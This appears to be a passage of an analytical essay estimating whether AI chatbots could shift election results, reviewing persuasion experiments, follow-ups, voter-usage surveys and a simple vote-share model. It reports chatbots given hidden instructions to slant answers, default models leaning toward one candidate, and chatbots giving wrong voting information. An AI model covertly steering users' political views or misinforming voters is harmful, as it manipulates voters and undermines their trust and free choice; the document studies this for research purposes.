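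The longest follow-up comes from the contest with expert persuaders. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 participants again, a median of ten months after their conversations. Among them, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a confidence interval of 0.4 to 3.3, so about 3% to 26% of it remained. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was also no longer detectable when people were offered a new bonus about four and a half months later and could give a share of it to the charity.

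Together, these figures suggest that most of the loss comes early. If people lost 60% of the effect every month, almost nothing would remain after ten months, but about a seventh did. The comparison is rough because the models and issues differed. Still, it means $p$ depends heavily on timing, so a conversation in the last week of a campaign should count for much more than one in the spring.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an effect on moral judgments that was no smaller after two weeks than at the start. The experiment had only about 50 participants, and the two-week result was barely statistically significant, so it adds little to the evidence from the larger follow-ups.

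For the presidential race, the effect was 2–3 points on a 100-point scale. A third of it remained after a month, which is less than one point. That is more than most campaign contact achieves, but the chatbot was openly trying to persuade people.

The lasting effects help answer one objection to all these experiments, that participants tell researchers what they seem to want to hear. People are unlikely to remember and repeat a polite answer ten months later.

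### Points on a scale and votes

These effects are easy to misread because researchers use "points" for different quantities. In the study of 707 issues, the "percentage points" that Hackenburg and colleagues report are steps on an agreement scale. Chen and colleagues report 20.3 points, meaning that about 20 more people in every hundred supported the policy. They counted each participant as either a supporter or not, so someone who moved from "neither agree nor disagree" to mild agreement counts as much as someone who moved from strong disagreement to strong agreement.

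How many people change sides depends on where they started. Suppose everyone's rating rises by $\delta$ points and people count as supporters above 50. The share who cross over is then roughly

$$\Delta V \approx \delta \times f,$$

where $f$ is the percentage of people at each point of the scale just below the middle. If opinions are spread evenly, $f$ is 1% and a three-point shift converts 3% of people. In a presidential race most voters sit near 0 or 100. If only 0.2% are at each point near the middle, the same shift converts 0.6%. On an obscure policy, with perhaps 2% at each point, it converts 6%. The same average movement can therefore mean ten times as many converts on one question as on another.

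In practice, people move by different amounts. Rand said that about one in 25 American participants, and one in ten in Canada and Poland, reported a change in voting intention after the conversation, according to News Central TV. One in 25 is more than the sketch would predict for a race in which nearly everyone is firmly decided, so perhaps a few people moved a long way while most barely moved. Some of those who changed their answer might also have done so without the chatbot's arguments.

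| Experiment | Participants | Comparison | What the effect counts | Effect at once | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, election candidates | 2,306 in the US; about 3,600 in Canada and Poland | random split between chatbots for rival candidates | points on a 0–100 preference scale | 2–3 in the US; up to 10 among opponents in Canada and Poland | about a third after a month (US) |
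| Hackenburg and colleagues, 707 UK issues | 76,977 | no persuasive conversation | points on a 0–100 agreement scale | 9.4 | 36–42% after a month (GPT-4o) |
| Chen and colleagues, two US policies | 12,988 | non-political video or blank page | people per hundred who take the chatbot's side | 20.3 and 13.6 | not measured |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, petitions | 14,779 | neutral chat with an AI | people per hundred who sign | 12.8 and 19.7 | one-off act |
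| Hackenburg and colleagues, ten UK policies | 4,055 | neutral chat with an AI | points on a 0–100 agreement scale | about 13 | 1.9 after about ten months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, donations | 2,888 | neutral chat with an AI | pence out of a £1 bonus | 21.3 | none detectable after 4.5 months |

Only the first row concerns candidates in an election, and it shows the smallest effect on people in general. Using one of the larger numbers to estimate votes would be a mistake even if every voter had the same conversation.

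### Why real conversations should do less

These results are probably close to an upper bound on what a default chatbot could do in a single conversation with the models of the time. The chatbot was told to change the participant's mind and tried to do so throughout the conversation. A default chatbot with a slight lean isn't trying to persuade, and most of its answer may be balanced.

Another reason is that the experimenters paid people to take part, whereas many voters would never start a political conversation with a chatbot. Participants in the study of 707 issues could collect their fee after two turns, but they continued for an average of seven. Hackenburg and colleagues concede in all three studies that such engagement may be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey.

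Nobody was campaigning to undo the chatbot's effect, either. In a campaign, someone who had just heard the case for a policy might see an advertisement against it that evening or argue about it at work. The follow-ups capture some of this, because participants went back to their ordinary lives between the conversation and the follow-up. If two parties sent equally persuasive chatbots to the same voters, much of the effect might cancel out, but none of these experiments tested that.

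The bound is not strict. Lin's participants knew the chatbot had an agenda and may have been on guard, while someone asking a familiar assistant about rent control probably isn't. Some of the models are also old, and Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that combining the most effective methods from 2025 would have raised the average effect from 9.4 points to 15.9. A developer's routine updates might produce part of that increase without anyone intending it.

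The largest gap in the evidence is the effect of hearing the same side from the same assistant every week for a year. Participants in some of the UK experiments had several conversations, but usually on different issues. The effects of repeated conversations might build up, as those of years of viewing did in Martin and Yurukoglu's model of Fox News, or each conversation might only restore whatever effect had faded since the last one. Even that would matter, because it would keep $p$ close to 1 for regular users as long as they kept asking.

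## Experiments in which a chatbot leaned or simply answered

A few experiments come closer to ordinary use than those in which a chatbot openly tried to persuade people. In one, researchers secretly slanted a chatbot and let people ask it whatever they liked, and it clearly influenced them. In others, researchers used ordinary models with no instruction to favour a side. These seemed to influence voters a little in one experiment but had no detectable effect in the largest and most careful one.

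### A hidden slant

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, talk with GPT-3.5. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a liberal, conservative or neutral version. They produced the slant by adding hidden text to each message, which included instructions on which side to take on the topic. Participants knew they would be talking with an AI but not that it might be biased.

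The slants were strong. On the Political Compass Test, the neutral version refused to take a stance on 76% of the statements, the conservative version on 6%, and the liberal version on none.

One task used four topics that few people know much about. Liberals usually support two, multifamily housing and the Lacey Act of 1900, a law against trade in illegally taken wildlife. Conservatives usually support the other two, unilateralism in foreign policy and covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than an ordinary marriage. Each participant gave an opinion on one topic from each pair before and after asking the chatbot about it. About 81% began by asking what the topic was, and only about 6% asked what the chatbot thought, so most used it much as they might use a search engine.

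The table shows how opinions changed compared with those of people who had the neutral chatbot.

| Topic usually supported by | Participants | With the liberal chatbot | With the conservative chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | Democrats | moved left | moved right |
| Conservatives | Republicans | moved left | no clear difference |
| Liberals | Democrats | no clear difference | moved right |
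| Liberals | Republicans | no clear difference | moved right |

The conservative chatbot had no clear effect on Republicans when the topic was one conservatives usually support. Fisher and colleagues think these participants already agreed and had little room to agree more strongly. The estimate is also imprecise, and its margin of error includes an effect almost as large as the one on Democrats.

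On the liberal topics, the liberal chatbot did no better than the neutral one, apparently because the neutral one also moved both parties to the left. This could matter for the scale argument, since the neutral version is the closest of the three to a default chatbot. But even an unslanted description of a law against wildlife trafficking might persuade people to support it. Everyone in the experiment talked with a chatbot, so we can't tell what participants would have thought after reading an encyclopedia entry instead.

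In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing leftover money among public safety, education, veterans' services and welfare. They submitted a budget, discussed it with the chatbot and then submitted a final version. Democrats who used the conservative chatbot moved about 8 percentage points of the budget out of education and welfare and into safety and veterans' services. Republicans who used the liberal chatbot moved about 8 points the other way. Republicans who used the conservative chatbot also shifted money in its direction. Across both parties, both slants and all four services, 12 of the 16 shifts differed significantly from those of people who used the neutral chatbot.

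Nearly half of the participants asked for the chatbot's opinion on the budget. The results may therefore apply well to people who ask a chatbot whom to vote for, but poorly to people who only want facts.

Fisher and colleagues also found no significant difference in the persuasion techniques the slanted chatbots used, such as appeals to values or authority. But the conservative chatbot emphasised citizens' safety and the sacrifices of veterans, while the liberal one emphasised a more equitable society and the needs of vulnerable residents. A default chatbot could also lean through emphasis, only more faintly, without getting any facts wrong.

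Writing assistants that suggest the next words as someone types could have a similar influence, and users might notice it even less. According to Fisher and colleagues, such suggestions had an effect in some earlier experiments but not in others.

### Whether knowing about the bias helps

About 54% of the people who used a slanted chatbot said afterwards that it was probably or definitely biased. They seem to have been swayed about as much as those who hadn't noticed. This is only weak evidence that noticing the bias doesn't protect people, because the groups were small and people may have noticed mainly when the slant in their own conversation was strong. People who said they knew more than average about AI were swayed somewhat less in a few of the comparisons, but Fisher and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis for later research.

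DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, ran a better test by randomly assigning who received a warning. In December 2025 and January 2026, they had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic belief that they held but most academic economists reject. Some believed, for example, that rent control is beneficial, and others that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers told ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view while remaining truthful, so the chatbot was steered.

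Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data was skewed toward sources that favored the other party. A stronger version of the warning also suggested that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had ties to that party and showed him with one of its politicians. Other participants read only that AI models can have biases, with no mention of a direction, and others saw a blank screen.

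Among people who saw the blank screen, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the stronger warning, it fell by 0.86 points, which DiGiuseppe and Robison report as a 28% reduction in persuasion, with a confidence interval of 16% to 40%. The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34% to 22%. The milder warning about the other party reduced persuasion by 23%. Both Democrats and Republicans responded to the warnings, and the small difference between them could be due to chance.

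The transcripts suggest that warned participants did not simply ignore ChatGPT. Those who got the stronger warning wrote more and argued back more.

Still, ChatGPT kept almost three-quarters of its persuasive effect even with the stronger warning. Because ChatGPT was defending the expert consensus, the warning also made people less willing to accept that consensus. The researchers warned people only about a bias against their own party. A Democrat who hears that chatbots lean left has less reason to be on guard than a Republican does. Publicity about a left lean might therefore weaken its effect on Republicans but do little to weaken its effect on Democrats.

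### Voters discuss Biden and Trump

In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) tested models that had no instruction to favour a candidate. They recruited 935 registered US voters, 695 of whom had five exchanges with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers told the models to discuss Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's policies but not to persuade anyone. The models were close to default chatbots, except that default chatbots aren't instructed to talk about politics.

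The models' answers favoured Biden whichever candidate the participant supported. This finding relies on ratings by Claude 3 Opus, one of the three models in the experiment, but a separate test that counted words and refusals also found a lean towards Biden. Across 18 models, answers about the benefits of Biden's policies averaged 170 words, compared with 147 for Trump's. The models refused to describe the drawbacks of Biden's policies 36% of the time, compared with 17% for Trump's.

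Participants divided 100 points between Biden and Trump before and after the conversation, and Biden's average rose from 50.8 to 52.4. Potter and colleagues counted anyone above 50 as a Biden voter and anyone below 50 as a Trump voter. By this count, Biden's lead grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points.

The lead grew by more than the average because people near the middle can change sides with a small shift. In a group of 695, a 3.9-point gain in the lead takes a net of only about 27 steps, where a step is a move from Trump to undecided or from undecided to Biden.

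About 24% of the undecided participants moved to Biden, and about 4% of Trump's supporters stopped supporting him. Biden's supporters stayed at an average of 93 points. If people had merely drifted toward the middle when asked a second time, Biden's supporters should have drifted too.

These figures cover only people who talked with a chatbot, and spending several minutes thinking about the candidates might change people's answers by itself. Potter and colleagues also had 240 people write down their thoughts about Biden and Trump without using a chatbot. After adjusting for starting preferences, people who talked with Claude moved 1.7 points further toward Biden than people who only wrote. The difference was 1.5 points for Llama and 2.3 for GPT-4, each with a margin of error of about 1.4 points.

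This comparison is much better evidence than the change in Biden's lead, but it may not be a true experiment. Potter and colleagues describe the data from the writing group as "additional" and say they collected it to address other possible explanations. The writing and chatting groups had similar demographics and starting preferences, but if the researchers did not assign people to them at random, another difference between the groups could explain part of the gap of about two points.

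Even if the conversations caused the shift, the models' lean may not have been the reason. Potter and colleagues acknowledge that they can't identify which feature of the conversations mattered. Undecided participants moved further toward Biden when the answers they received favoured him more strongly. The lean could explain this, but participants who were already warming to Biden may also have asked questions that drew friendlier answers about him.

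Trump's supporters responded differently. Llama favoured Biden most strongly but moved them by less than a point, while Claude and GPT-4 moved them by more than three. Some complained about the slant and became firmer in their support for Trump. One participant said the AI made valid points and "wasn't biased". These results fit the idea that a slight lean can work better than a blatant one because people don't resist it, but the groups of Trump supporters were small, so the differences between them are uncertain.

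### The same models with and without an instruction

The most direct test of whether a default chatbot moves opinions is in the 2026 revision of the study by Aldahoul and colleagues that also compared chatbots with real voters. They asked 1,523 people to choose a side on policy proposals about gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. Before answering, participants either had no conversation, talked with a chatbot told to present both sides, or talked with a model the researchers had classified as liberal or conservative on that topic. Some of these models had a hidden instruction to argue for their side, while others discussed the topic without one, which the researchers call natural conversation.

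Participants had to chat for at least three minutes. They all saw the same invitation to ask for an explanation, pros and cons, or a debate, regardless of the model's instructions.

Telling the models to take a side moved people 10.6 percentage points further toward the model's side than natural conversation did. Natural conversation moved people 0.2 points away from the model's side, which is indistinguishable from zero.

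Aldahoul and colleagues report their results mainly as *odds ratios*. If a share $p$ of people choose one side, the odds of choosing it are

$$\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If 50% of one group and 60% of another choose an option, the odds are 1 and 1.5, so the odds ratio between the groups is 1.5. A ratio of 1 means no difference. In this experiment, a ratio above 1 means that people moved toward their model's side. For natural conversation, the ratio was 0.98 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.17).

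The same odds ratio changes a probability by different amounts depending on where it starts. A ratio of 0.98 would lower a 50% chance of choosing a side to 49.5%, but a 95% chance only to 94.9%. Many people have firm views on guns and immigration, so the average change is smaller than the ratio might suggest. If the ends of the interval convert to percentage points at about the same rate as the study's other results, the effect of natural conversation could range from about −1.8 to +1.4 points.

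Aldahoul and colleagues also report a combined effect of 3.5 points, which they describe as larger than the effects of campaign advertising. This figure averages steered and natural conversations, so it does not measure the effect of a default chatbot and would have been lower with fewer steered conversations.

### Why the experiment stopped early

Before collecting data, the researchers registered a rule to stop the experiment early if the chance of finding a statistically significant effect of natural conversation was below 20%. After about 1,500 participants, they calculated that if the trend so far held, continuing to the maximum sample would have practically no chance of producing a significant result.

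Stopping this way saves money and does not create a false positive, but it adds little evidence that the true effect is zero. This is because the calculation assumed that the trend so far would continue, and with an observed effect of −0.2 points, the result was bound to be low. The confidence interval better shows what the experiment rules out.

The interval does exclude the smallest effect that Aldahoul and colleagues decided in advance to treat as meaningful. They set this threshold at an odds ratio of 1.25 for each side separately. Comparing the liberal and conservative models with each other counts the effect twice, so the corresponding ratio is $1.25^2$, or about 1.56. By the same rough conversion, that is nearly four percentage points, more than ten times the shift in the vote that Martin and Yurukoglu found from 2.5 extra minutes of Fox News a week. An effect below the threshold could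 therefore still be useful to a campaign.

It is also unclear how much the natural conversations leaned. The researchers classified the models by their short survey answers, which exaggerate the lean of ordinary replies. They report that natural conversations ended on the model's side 50% of the time, compared with 60% for steered ones, and treat this as a check that the instruction worked. But the gap is so close to the 10.6-point effect on opinions that the measure may reflect which side participants chose rather than how slanted the chatbot's replies were. If the replies were nearly balanced, the experiment would show that these models' survey leans do not carry over to conversation, not that people can read slightly slanted answers without being influenced.

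### What changed after the 2025 version

The first version of the study, from May 2025, reached the opposite conclusion. Its title described chatbots as "persuasive even in informational contexts". In two rounds in January and February 2025, the researchers asked 1,500 people four policy questions each and provided a chatbot for some of the questions, chosen at random. People who had the chatbot were about 5 percentage points more likely to agree with the position it had given in the earlier survey, with a margin of error of nearly 3 points.

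The chatbots were not instructed to persuade. About two-thirds of participants' messages asked for information, about 15% debated the chatbot, and 3.5% asked for its opinion. This seemed to be the kind of evidence that would support the argument about scale.

However, the 2025 design used only one model on one side of each topic, a weakness that the revision removed. GPT-4o took the liberal side on guns and healthcare, while two smaller models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral Nemo, took the conservative side on immigration and policing. People with a chatbot also spent a median of 225 seconds on a question, compared with 16 seconds for those without one. If thinking longer about border security makes people favour it, that change would have looked like persuasion by a conservative chatbot.

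The revision assigned both liberal and conservative models to each topic. Suppose that discussing a topic at all moves people $t$ points to the right, that every chatbot has a shared lean worth another $m$ points, and that a model's own lean adds $k$ points toward its side. People with a conservative model then move by $t+m+k$, and people with a liberal model by $t+m-k$. The difference between them is

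$$(t+m+k)-(t+m-k)=2k.$$

The effect of thinking about the topic, $t$, drops out. In the 2025 version, the measured effect on a conservative topic was the whole sum, $t+m+k$.

Problems with the two smaller models are another reason to doubt the earlier result. The largest effects in 2025 were on immigration (7 points) and policing (8 points), the topics those models covered. In the revision, Aldahoul and colleagues dropped both models and two others from part of the comparison with voters because of refusals, unstable answers or sensitivity to the order of the options. When the researchers shuffled the options in one survey, Llama 3.2 1B matched its earlier answers no more often than chance. If a model has no stable position on immigration, it is hard to see how agreement with that position could measure the model's influence.

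The revision also used newer models and replaced healthcare with taxes, so the 5-point effect may have been at least partly real. But the revision is the stronger study, and the researchers deserve credit for withdrawing their own striking claim. The earlier experiment had a design flaw even though they had preregistered it.

### A shared lean could still be hidden

The revised design has a drawback for the scale argument because the subtraction that removes $t$ also removes $m$, the lean that all the chatbots share. If every model moved people two points to the left on every topic, the comparison between liberal and conservative models would not detect that shift.

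Aldahoul and colleagues also compared each group with people who had no conversation or a balanced one. The odds ratio was 0.97 for natural conversations with conservative models and 0.99 for those with liberal models. Both ratios appear to be for choosing the conservative side, since dividing 0.97 by 0.99 gives the main result of 0.98. A shared left lean would push both ratios below 1, but these are so close to 1 that chance could easily explain the difference.

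A balanced conversation did not clearly move people either. Its odds ratio compared with no conversation was 1.03 (90% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.27). So the experiment showed no sign of a large shared effect, but it was not designed to detect a small one.

### Where the experiments conflict

| Experiment | Instruction to the chatbot | What people decided | Compared with | Immediate result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
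| Fisher and colleagues | hidden liberal or conservative slant | opinions on obscure topics; a city budget | a neutral chatbot | clear shifts toward the slant in most cases |
| Aldahoul and colleagues, revised, steered | hidden instruction to argue one side | a side on a policy proposal | the same models without the instruction | 10.6 points toward the model's side |
| Potter and colleagues | discuss both candidates' policies | 100 points divided between Biden and Trump | people who wrote down their thoughts | 1.5 to 2.3 points toward Biden |
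| Aldahoul and colleagues, 2025 version | none to take a side | yes or no on a policy proposal | no conversation | about 5 points toward the model's side |
| Aldahoul and colleagues, revised, natural | none to take a side | a side on a policy proposal | models on the other side, no conversation or a balanced one | −0.2 points |

The experiments consistently show that a chatbot with a hidden instruction to favour a side can sway people. The results differ for models without such an instruction, mainly between Potter's study and the revised experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues.

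The studies' different comparisons may explain part of the gap between the two results. Potter and colleagues compared people who used a chatbot with people who did not, so their result includes any lean the three models shared. The main comparison in the revised study cancels out a shared lean. If chatbots in general favoured Biden but did not differ much from one another, Potter and colleagues would find an effect and the revised study would not. The near-zero results for the separate groups count against this explanation, but not decisively.

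The topics were also different. Models that write more about the benefits of Biden's policies might still give balanced accounts of a gun law. But most voters in 2024 already had firm opinions about Biden and Trump, and campaign experiments suggest that such opinions barely move shortly before a general election. Potter's result is therefore more surprising than an effect on an obscure policy would be, which is a good reason to repeat the experiment with a clearly random comparison group.

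Potter's measure was more sensitive to small changes, because the revised study counted a change of mind only if someone switched sides on the question. The two results may therefore be compatible. A shift of one or two points on a 100-point scale could easily lead too few people to switch sides for a study of 1,523 people to detect.

Conversation length probably doesn't explain the conflict. Participants sent Fisher's chatbots about five messages on average, had five exchanges with Potter's, and asked about three questions in the 2025 version of Aldahoul's study. Differences between the models could matter more. Potter and colleagues used models from 2024, while the revised study included much newer ones, and developers may have reduced the lean in the meantime.

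Results also differ on who is easiest to persuade. Fisher's slanted chatbots shifted people in the opposing party, and Potter's models shifted Trump supporters but not Biden supporters, who had little room to shift. In the revised study by Aldahoul and colleagues, people shifted less when a model favored the opposing party. The researchers had predicted no difference, and their pilot had suggested the opposite, so they want the result replicated before relying on it.

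All of these experiments measured opinions immediately after one session. None compared a default chatbot with a copy of the same model whose answers researchers had corrected for its lean. That comparison would isolate the shared lean directly, but the experiment would have to be large. The revised study's margin of error was about 1.6 points, and shrinking it to 0.3 points with the same design would take more than 40,000 people.

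## How many voters ask chatbots, and what a small shift would add up to

A chatbot's effect on an election depends both on how far it moves its average user and on how many voters ask it about the election. For the US midterms of November 2026, survey estimates of how many voters do so differ by a factor of five.

### Between 8% and 40%

The low estimate comes from Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026). In mid-October, 8% of the 5,273 adults surveyed said they were using chatbots to find information about the elections. The high estimate comes from a study by the National Conference on Citizenship, an American civic organisation, and researchers at the Carter Center. In that study, 40% of Americans had used AI for at least one election task, up from 28% two weeks earlier, according to Lebanon24's Arabic news report *الذكاء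 الاصطناعي يدخل صناديق الاقتراع الأميركية.. 36% استشاروه بشأن المرشحين*.

Much of the gap probably comes from differences in the survey questions. A woman who once asked ChatGPT when the polls close counts towards the 40%, because one task is enough, but she might well say no if a pollster asks whether she is using chatbots to find election information. When NCoC counted only people who had used a chatbot to learn about candidates for Congress or governor, its figure was 25%, up from 14% two weeks before. Timing may therefore matter too, since a survey in mid-October misses people who do their research in the last few days before the election.

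The 40% figure is hard to reconcile with Pew Research Center's estimate that about half of adults use chatbots at all. Together, they would mean that four in five users had turned to a chatbot for some election task, compared with about one in six on Pew's own figure. WXYZ's *Some young Michigan voters are turning to AI for political research* gives a third estimate, from the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation, that 20% of AI users had used it for political issues, elections or voting. If half of adults are users, that is a tenth of all adults, which is close to Pew's figure. NCoC's figure may be higher because its respondents counted the AI summaries above search results, or because its sample included unusually keen users.

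Other pollsters asked related questions. AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026) and a February survey by Pew Research Center (2026) asked about news in general. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* describes a poll that asked 1,892 registered voters about their plans. Prem and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI Election Policy*, cite a 2024 survey by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) reports how many of 1,000 adults never use chatbots to learn about politics.

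| Source | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, October 2026 | using chatbots for information on the 2026 elections | 8% |
| AP-NORC, 2026 | using chatbots for news | 11% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | using chatbots to get news | 13% |
| Caucus AI, May 2026 | planning to seek political information from chatbots | 15% |
| NCoC, autumn 2026 | learning about candidates for Congress or governor | 25% |
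| Bipartisan Policy Center, 2024 | asking AI about elections at least monthly | 27% |
| NCoC, autumn 2026 | at least one election task | 40% |
| Verasight, April 2026 | any answer other than "never" on informing oneself about politics | about 44% |

The shares rise roughly as the definition gets looser, and the year explains very little of the difference between them. The 2024 figure of 27% is more than three times Pew's 2026 figure, even though AP-NORC found that use of chatbots for news nearly doubled in between.

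Much of the difference between estimates comes from whether they count occasional users. In another survey, Pew Research Center found that 2% of adults get news from chatbots often, 7% sometimes and 16% rarely, while 75% never do. Either 9% or 25% would be an accurate total, depending on whether it includes those who rarely do.

Reports can also apply the same percentage to different groups. Prem and Kshirsagar write that 42% of US adults use chatbots to search for information, citing Pew. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* gives Pew's 42% as a share of chatbot users, which would be about 21% of adults.

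In Britain, the think tank Demos found that one in five adults had used a chatbot or an AI search service to find information about the 2026 elections, according to the newsletter Anchor Change. That is more than 10 million people. The figure includes AI search as well as chatbots, so it isn't strictly comparable with any row of the table.

### What voters ask for

A chatbot can slant an answer only if the answer has some political content. Of the 8% in Pew Research Center's October survey, 76% asked where candidates stood on the issues, 71% checked claims they had come across elsewhere, and 65% asked about candidates' lives and careers. Forty percent, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions for how to vote. The same share wanted practical help, such as finding a polling place, and some people wanted both.

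The 3% fits the reluctance that Verasight found in April, when about 63% of adults said they would not be comfortable using a chatbot to help choose a candidate, and 38% were completely uncomfortable.

Voters who ask chatbots may do so mostly about races that get little coverage. Several told NPR that they relied on chatbots for down-ballot races. One man in Nashville used them to learn about local candidates, but not for the House or Senate. Another, in West Virginia, spent hours going through his whole ballot with ChatGPT and still had the county commission left to look up. National surveys may therefore be a poor guide to chatbots' reach in a particular race. A chatbot that 8% of adults consult about "the elections" might be one of dozens of sources on a senator but one of very few on a county commissioner.

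Reach among voters may also differ from reach among adults, because older people are more likely to vote in midterms and less likely to use chatbots for election information. In Pew's October survey, 11% of people under 50 were using chatbots this way, against 4% of people aged 50 and over. If the older group cast 60% of the votes, reach among voters would be 6.8%, compared with 8% among adults. This assumes that chatbot users vote as often as others their age, which may be wrong, since people who look up candidates are probably more likely to vote.

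### Search summaries and company logs

Many people read AI-written answers about politics without opening a chatbot, because search engines now put them above the ordinary results. Princeton CITP cites a finding that 65% of Americans see such summaries at least sometimes. That figure covers every subject, so the share who see them on political questions can't be higher and is probably much lower. Still, Caucus AI expects far more voters to get AI election information from search than from chatbots.

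Combining the 65% with an effect measured in conversations would be a mistake, because a summary could have a much smaller effect than a conversation. A summary is short, it comes with links to other pages, and the reader can't argue with it. Its effect needs to be measured in separate experiments.

Usage logs would avoid errors from people forgetting or misreporting what they did. But logs are usually summarised by the share of *messages* on each topic, which is a poor guide to the share of *people* who ask. Suppose one message in 200 is about politics and the average user sends 100 messages in the month before an election. That averages half a political message per user, which could mean that half of all users asked one question each or that 5% asked ten each, a tenfold difference in reach.

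A developer could count people instead, since it knows which account sent each message. But it still wouldn't know which users are registered voters, or whether someone asking about a senator can vote for her. Logs can also include political questions unrelated to voting, such as a student's questions for an essay on the filibuster. Surveys and logs would be most useful if users gave permission to link them.

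### From reach to votes

The earlier formula gave the number of people moved in a population of $N$. Leaving out $N$ gives the change in a candidate's vote share:

$$\Delta V = r \times e \times p.$$

As before, $r$ is reach, $e$ the average effect and $p$ persistence, with $e$ now measured in percentage points of the vote.

Each voter who switches sides moves the margin between two candidates by two votes, because one candidate loses a vote and the other gains one. If the chatbot instead persuades a supporter to vote rather than stay home, the margin moves by only one vote.

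Only the net shift counts toward $e$. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* describes a test in which reporters posed as voters with different politics. After two or three prompts, four of the five chatbots gave both the liberal and the conservative voter a list of candidates who matched their politics. Such a list could decide someone's vote for the state assembly, but if these lists serve both sides equally well, they add nothing to $e$, however many people ask for them.

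| Scenario | Voters reached | Lasting effect on them, $e \times p$ | Change in vote share | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | any share | 0 points | 0 | 0 |
| Small | 8% | 0.5 points | 0.04 points | 0.08 points |
| Large | 40% | 2 points | 0.8 points | 1.6 points |

None of these scenarios is a forecast. The two shares of voters come from the lowest and highest estimates for the midterms, but the half-point and two-point figures are invented to show how the answer changes with the inputs. The main experiment on default chatbots is as consistent with the first scenario as with the second.

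In an election with five million votes, 2,000 people change sides in the small scenario, which moves the margin by 4,000 votes. In the large scenario, 40,000 people change sides and the margin moves by 80,000. The large shift is 20 times the small one because it assumes 5 times the reach and 4 times the effect. Uncertainty about how many voters ask chatbots therefore contributes slightly more to the gap than the invented range of effects does.

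The large scenario is deliberately extreme. Its 40% includes people who only looked up a polling place. Using NCoC's 25% for people who learned about candidates cuts the change in vote share to 0.5 points. The scenario's lasting effect of 2 points is also high. When researchers told chatbots to argue for a presidential candidate, the effect that remained after a month was less than one point on a preference scale.

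### Set against real margins

Margins in close elections vary widely. By the official results, George W. Bush won Florida in 2000 by 537 votes, or 0.009 percentage points. Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 by 11,779 votes, or 0.24 points, and Donald Trump won Wisconsin in 2024 by 0.86 points and Pennsylvania by 1.7. Chatbots cannot have affected the first two elections, which took place before ChatGPT existed, but the margins give a sense of how large a shift would be needed to change a close result.

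The small scenario's 0.08-point shift would have reversed only the Florida result. The large scenario's 1.6-point shift would have reversed all the results except Pennsylvania's, where it falls just short. In each case, the shift would have had to favour the losing candidate.

Turning the formula round gives the lasting effect that would just cancel a margin $M$:

$$e \times p = \frac{M}{2r}.$$

| Contest | Margin | Lasting effect needed at 8% reach | Lasting effect needed at 40% reach |
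|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, 2000 | 0.009 points | 0.06 points | 0.01 points |
| Georgia, 2020 | 0.24 points | 1.5 points | 0.3 points |
| Wisconsin, 2024 | 0.86 points | 5.4 points | 1.1 points |
| Pennsylvania, 2024 | 1.7 points | 10.6 points | 2.1 points |

If a default chatbot reached 8% of voters, it would need a lasting effect of more than five points to overturn a result like Wisconsin's. That is implausible for a slight lean, because chatbots told to persuade had a smaller effect in the US presidential experiment. If it reached 40%, it would need an effect of about one point, which is much harder to dismiss. Florida's margin was so small that almost anything, including the weather, could have changed the result, so it would not be remarkable if a chatbot could have too.

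Looking at single famous contests also exaggerates the danger, because most contests are not that close. Suppose the margins of competitive races are spread evenly between a five-point win for one party and a five-point win for the other. A push that moves the margin by $s$ points reverses only the races that the disfavoured party would have won by less than $s$, or $s/10$ of competitive races. That is one race in 125 in the small scenario and about one in six in the large one.

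But a lean that chatbots share pushes every race in the same direction. In the large scenario, it would reverse about six of forty such races, all in favor of the same party, which could decide who controls a legislature. In the small scenario, the expected number of reversed races is about one-third.

### When opinions do not become votes

The calculation needs an effect on votes, but most experiments measure something else, such as opinions on policy. Someone persuaded to support a tax proposal may still vote for the party that opposes it, because she cares more about abortion or has always voted for that party. If one in five people who change sides on a policy also changed their vote, a two-point effect on opinion would mean a 0.4-point effect on votes. Nobody has measured that fraction for chatbots, and it could be close to zero in a race with party labels on the ballot.

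Ballot measures are an exception because people vote on the policy itself. A change in someone's opinion of the policy can therefore affect their vote more directly, although they still have to turn out.

The scenarios also assume that people who ask chatbots are as easy to persuade as the participants in an experiment. People who look up a candidate may be easier to persuade because they are undecided, or harder because they read carefully and check the answer elsewhere. The voter in Nashville told NPR that he often checks one chatbot's information against another's, which catches errors but would not remove a lean that both chatbots share.

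Distrust may also limit the effect. Only about 22% of Americans in the NCoC study had much or reasonable confidence that AI could give impartial information about candidates, according to Lebanon24. People who distrust an answer may discount it, as participants in the warning experiment partly did. The study also found that Republicans and Democrats used chatbots for the election at similar rates, so a shared lean would reach supporters of both parties.

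Chatbots can affect turnout without persuading anyone, by giving wrong information about how to vote. In October, researchers for Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit, put voters' questions to seven widely used AI products. NPR reports that 5.9% of the answers about how to vote contained errors that could lead someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. According to Pew's October figures, about 3% of adults asked chatbots for such information. If each asked one question and the same error rate applied, roughly 0.2% of adults would have received a misleading answer, five times the share who change sides in the small scenario.

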